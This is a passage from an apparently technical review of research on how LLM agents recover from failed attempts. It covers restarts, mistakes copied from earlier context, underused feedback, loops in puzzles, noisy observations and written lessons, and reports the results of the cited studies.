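The evidence for that assumption comes from Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of software problems in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent and every problem equally hard, three attempts would solve 98.6%. Yang explains the gap by setting p₁, the chance that a retry succeeds after a failure, to 0.113. In a task of eight steps, each step would then be 7.1 times as likely to go wrong after a failed attempt.

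But differences in difficulty could explain the same figures. Suppose the agent is able to solve 81.2% of the problems, and solves 93.7% of those on any given attempt. It would then solve 76.1% of all the problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, even if earlier failures did no harm. Two other agents in Yang's results start afresh on each attempt, yet fall even further short of the prediction that assumes independent attempts. USEagent solved 49.5% in five attempts, compared with a predicted 86.7%, and OpenHands solved 44.1%, compared with 79.0%. Yang attributes those gaps to task difficulty, which could also explain much or all of Verdent's.

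Yang and Gumaan agree that a failed attempt in the context can harm the next one. They disagree about clean restarts mainly because Yang treats each restart as a new random draw, while Gumaan's agent had no randomness. A clean restart discards the diagnosis of the failure, but with random sampling it can produce a different action. Verma's small coding models, for example, did better with fresh attempts than with repairs. Without randomness, the harness has to change the context to get a different action, and Gumaan advises doing this without adding the failed action.

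Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, tested restarts with two recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on bugs in a Python mathematics library. They used recorded attempts to calculate how often an agent with a budget of 30 model calls would have succeeded if it had restarted after 16. Luna's success rate would have risen from 82.9% to 85.1%, while DeepSeek's would have fallen from 68.6% to 26.3%, because DeepSeek often needed more than 16 calls. Luna's gain came from a single failed attempt and disappeared when the researchers added more tasks.

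They also give a formula for the value of a restart. Let q be the chance that the current attempt will succeed if it continues, and p the chance that a fresh one will succeed with the remaining budget. If an alarm restarts a share τ of the attempts that would fail and a share φ of those that would succeed, the success rate changes by

(1 − q)τp − qφ(1 − p)

With q = 0.5, τ = 0.9 and φ = 0.1, the alarm is right 90% of the time. Starting over whenever it fires lowers success by 5 points if a fresh attempt never works, and raises it by 35 points if a fresh attempt works 80% of the time. Detecting that an agent is stuck is therefore only useful if the agent has a decent chance of succeeding on a fresh attempt.

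In another of their tests, the harness cleared Luna's conversation after three badly formatted replies in a row but kept the files it had edited. No runs ended in formatting errors after this change, but the cost rose by 57% and Luna succeeded in none of 20 attempts, compared with one of 20 without the reset. The retained files may have contained the original mistake. Luna almost never fixed these bugs with or without the reset, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

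Deleting a failed exchange can also make an agent give up. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When they removed the failed exchange, Llama models often stopped instead of trying again. Keeping the exchange and reporting the error in a new user message avoided this. This method raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It brought no measurable gain on Kraishan's tasks, and it wasn't the best method for every model.

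### Copied mistakes in larger models

Gumaan's models are tiny by current standards. Within each family, the larger model copied less. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero copying at about 38 billion parameters, but this estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out, and Gumaan warns against relying on it.

Studies of larger models have found related effects without measuring corrective gain. *Contextual Drag* (2026) had models attempt problems with a failed draft in their context. Their new answers stayed close to the draft's mistakes, even when the prompt labelled the draft as incorrect. The effect was strongest in smaller open models, but frontier models also got somewhat worse. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gave seven open models hard science questions with earlier mistakes in the context. More than 75% of their wrong answers repeated one of those mistakes.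 With four options and one earlier mistake, a wrong answer chosen at random would repeat that mistake a third of the time.

Training a model to reason may help more than making it larger. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more errors in a long task after seeing their own earlier errors, and that using larger models didn't solve this. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong.

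### Good feedback that models don't fully use

Models can also fail to use feedback much more detailed than an ordinary error message. *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking on nine sets of problems. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, and the model being tested could revise its answer up to ten times. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but software hid the final answer from the model being tested.

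With detailed feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with about 47% when it was told only that its answers were wrong. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the good feedback. The best models stayed 15 to 25 points short on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that the two versions of Claude never solved. Depending on the task, it labeled 63% to 100% of them as failures by the solver to use clear feedback, and most of the rest as the result of poor feedback. Its labels matched human labels 96% of the time.

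This category includes both stubbornness and lack of ability. A model may identify step three as wrong and still be unable to correct it. For instance, no model scored above 20% on an unfamiliar kind of multiplication, which looks more like a lack of skill. The multiple-choice results are better evidence of stubbornness, because models often returned to one or two options that had already been shown to be wrong.

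Every earlier answer stayed in the context, so copying could have contributed. The researchers tested one remedy, somewhat like Gumaan's block, in which they sampled 25 new answers, discarded any that had already failed, and picked from the rest. This helped more than extra randomness alone, but the models still fell short. They found no clear link between the problem and a model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject, or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

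### When the agent needs another route

An agent may also repeat a failed action because it can't come up with a better one. Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hell or High Water* with 830 database questions and 4,450 functions, which the agent had to find with a search tool. At least two separate sets of functions could answer each question. In the harder condition, the harness disabled the first suitable function the agent tried and told the agent to use a different one. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

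| Model | All functions available | First choice disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.1 | 35.3 |

Every model lost more than a third of its accuracy, even though the error message was explicit. In 53% to 66% of the failures, the agent's searches never found the function it needed. In another 12% to 26%, the searches returned the function but the agent didn't use it. When Qwen had only the three relevant functions to choose from, disabling one did little harm. These agents mostly had trouble finding an alternative, and neither a clearer error message nor a cleaner context would fix that.

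In another test, the researchers gave agents only functions that couldn't answer the question. Llama 3.3 often gave up early, while Qwen2.5 usually kept trying until it ran out of turns. All five models in the main test are old, and the study did not include reasoning models.

### Loops in puzzles

An agent solving a puzzle can keep returning to the same positions without ever getting an error message. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 on the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models made one move at a time, saw the new position after each move, and had the full history in their context.

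Both models began to fail with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They kept returning to earlier positions, and with eight disks they then repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time. Writing a complete solution may be easier because the puzzle is famous and models can recall the answer from training. Copying from the move history could also explain some of the loops, but the study didn't test the models without that history. The results come from single runs.

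*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested models on the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 3 by 3 grid. In one test, each model received the current board, a list of legal moves and its last move, and then chose its next move. None of the four models solved any of the 50 puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% and Llama 3.1 8B in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually moved tiles aimlessly until it reached the limit of 50 moves.

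Copying can't explain most of these loops, because the models had access only to their last move. They also had no record of which boards they had visited, and a run ended the first time a board repeated. A person with no memory of earlier boards would probably return to them too. The test shows that a list of legal moves can't replace a plan, but it gives little evidence about how the models would use a full history.

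The same study found that feedback could help when GPT-5-Thinking planned a whole sequence of moves. With a prompt that demonstrated a search method, it solved 30% of the puzzles on the first attempt. It reached 68% with up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid board, with an explanation of what had gone wrong and the length of the shortest solution. Some of this gain must come from the extra attempts themselves.

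### When wrong observations help

Even a false observation might help an agent break out of a loop. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) used a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, some of which block others, so the agent has to work out the order in which to move them. On a physical robot, OpenAI's o1 reached an 80% success rate within 11 steps when given photographs, although it misread about a fifth of the results in them. It took 15 steps to reach the same rate when given an exact description of each part's position. There were only ten trials with each kind of input, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

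A follow-up experiment tested GPT-4o in a simulation that sometimes reported the opposite of what its action had done. With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3% of 30 trials. With 40% of the reports reversed, its success rate was 2.85 times as high, or about two in three. The success rate fell again when more than 40% were reversed.

GPT-4o did best when the reports were wrong 40% of the time. If an action is equally likely to work or fail, such a report carries only about 0.03 bits of information, compared with one bit for an accurate report, so GPT-4o made poor use of accurate feedback.

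Zenkri and Brock suggest that noise in the reports breaks up loops. They counted a loop whenever a sequence of at least three actions appeared twice in a trial. About 80% of trials had a loop when the reports were accurate, and that share was about a quarter lower at the best noise level. However, success could also explain the drop in loops, because a trial that succeeds quickly has fewer actions in which a loop could appear. If the benefit does come from variety, adding randomness to the agent's choices would be safer than giving it false reports.

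### Written lessons

Reflexion, the 2023 method that turns a failure into written advice, fits Gumaan's rule fairly well. Adding the advice changes the context that led to the failure, and a lesson such as "check the date format first" doesn't have to include the failed call.

The lesson can still be wrong, because the model writes it. In BuilderBench, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly blamed the gripper for a fallen cube.

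More recent experiments offer only indirect evidence on whether such notes help. In one condition of Jiang and colleagues' study, the Llama models wrote their own criticism of each failed answer. This self-criticism generally helped more than simply being told the answer was wrong, but less than criticism from GPT-4.1 mini. The models could see the correct answer while they wrote, so the result is a best case. The format of notes also seems to matter, since agents in SciCrafter, the redstone benchmark, did better with findings in a fixed format than with free summaries.

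For each of four bugs, Jain and Vedam gave Luna a clean copy of the project and all its own failed patches, labelled as failures. Luna solved none of the bugs in 12 calls each, but it had never solved them that quickly before either. The patches also came without any lesson drawn from them. None of these experiments compared written lessons with the same number of fresh attempts without them, so we can't tell whether a lesson helps more than simply trying again.
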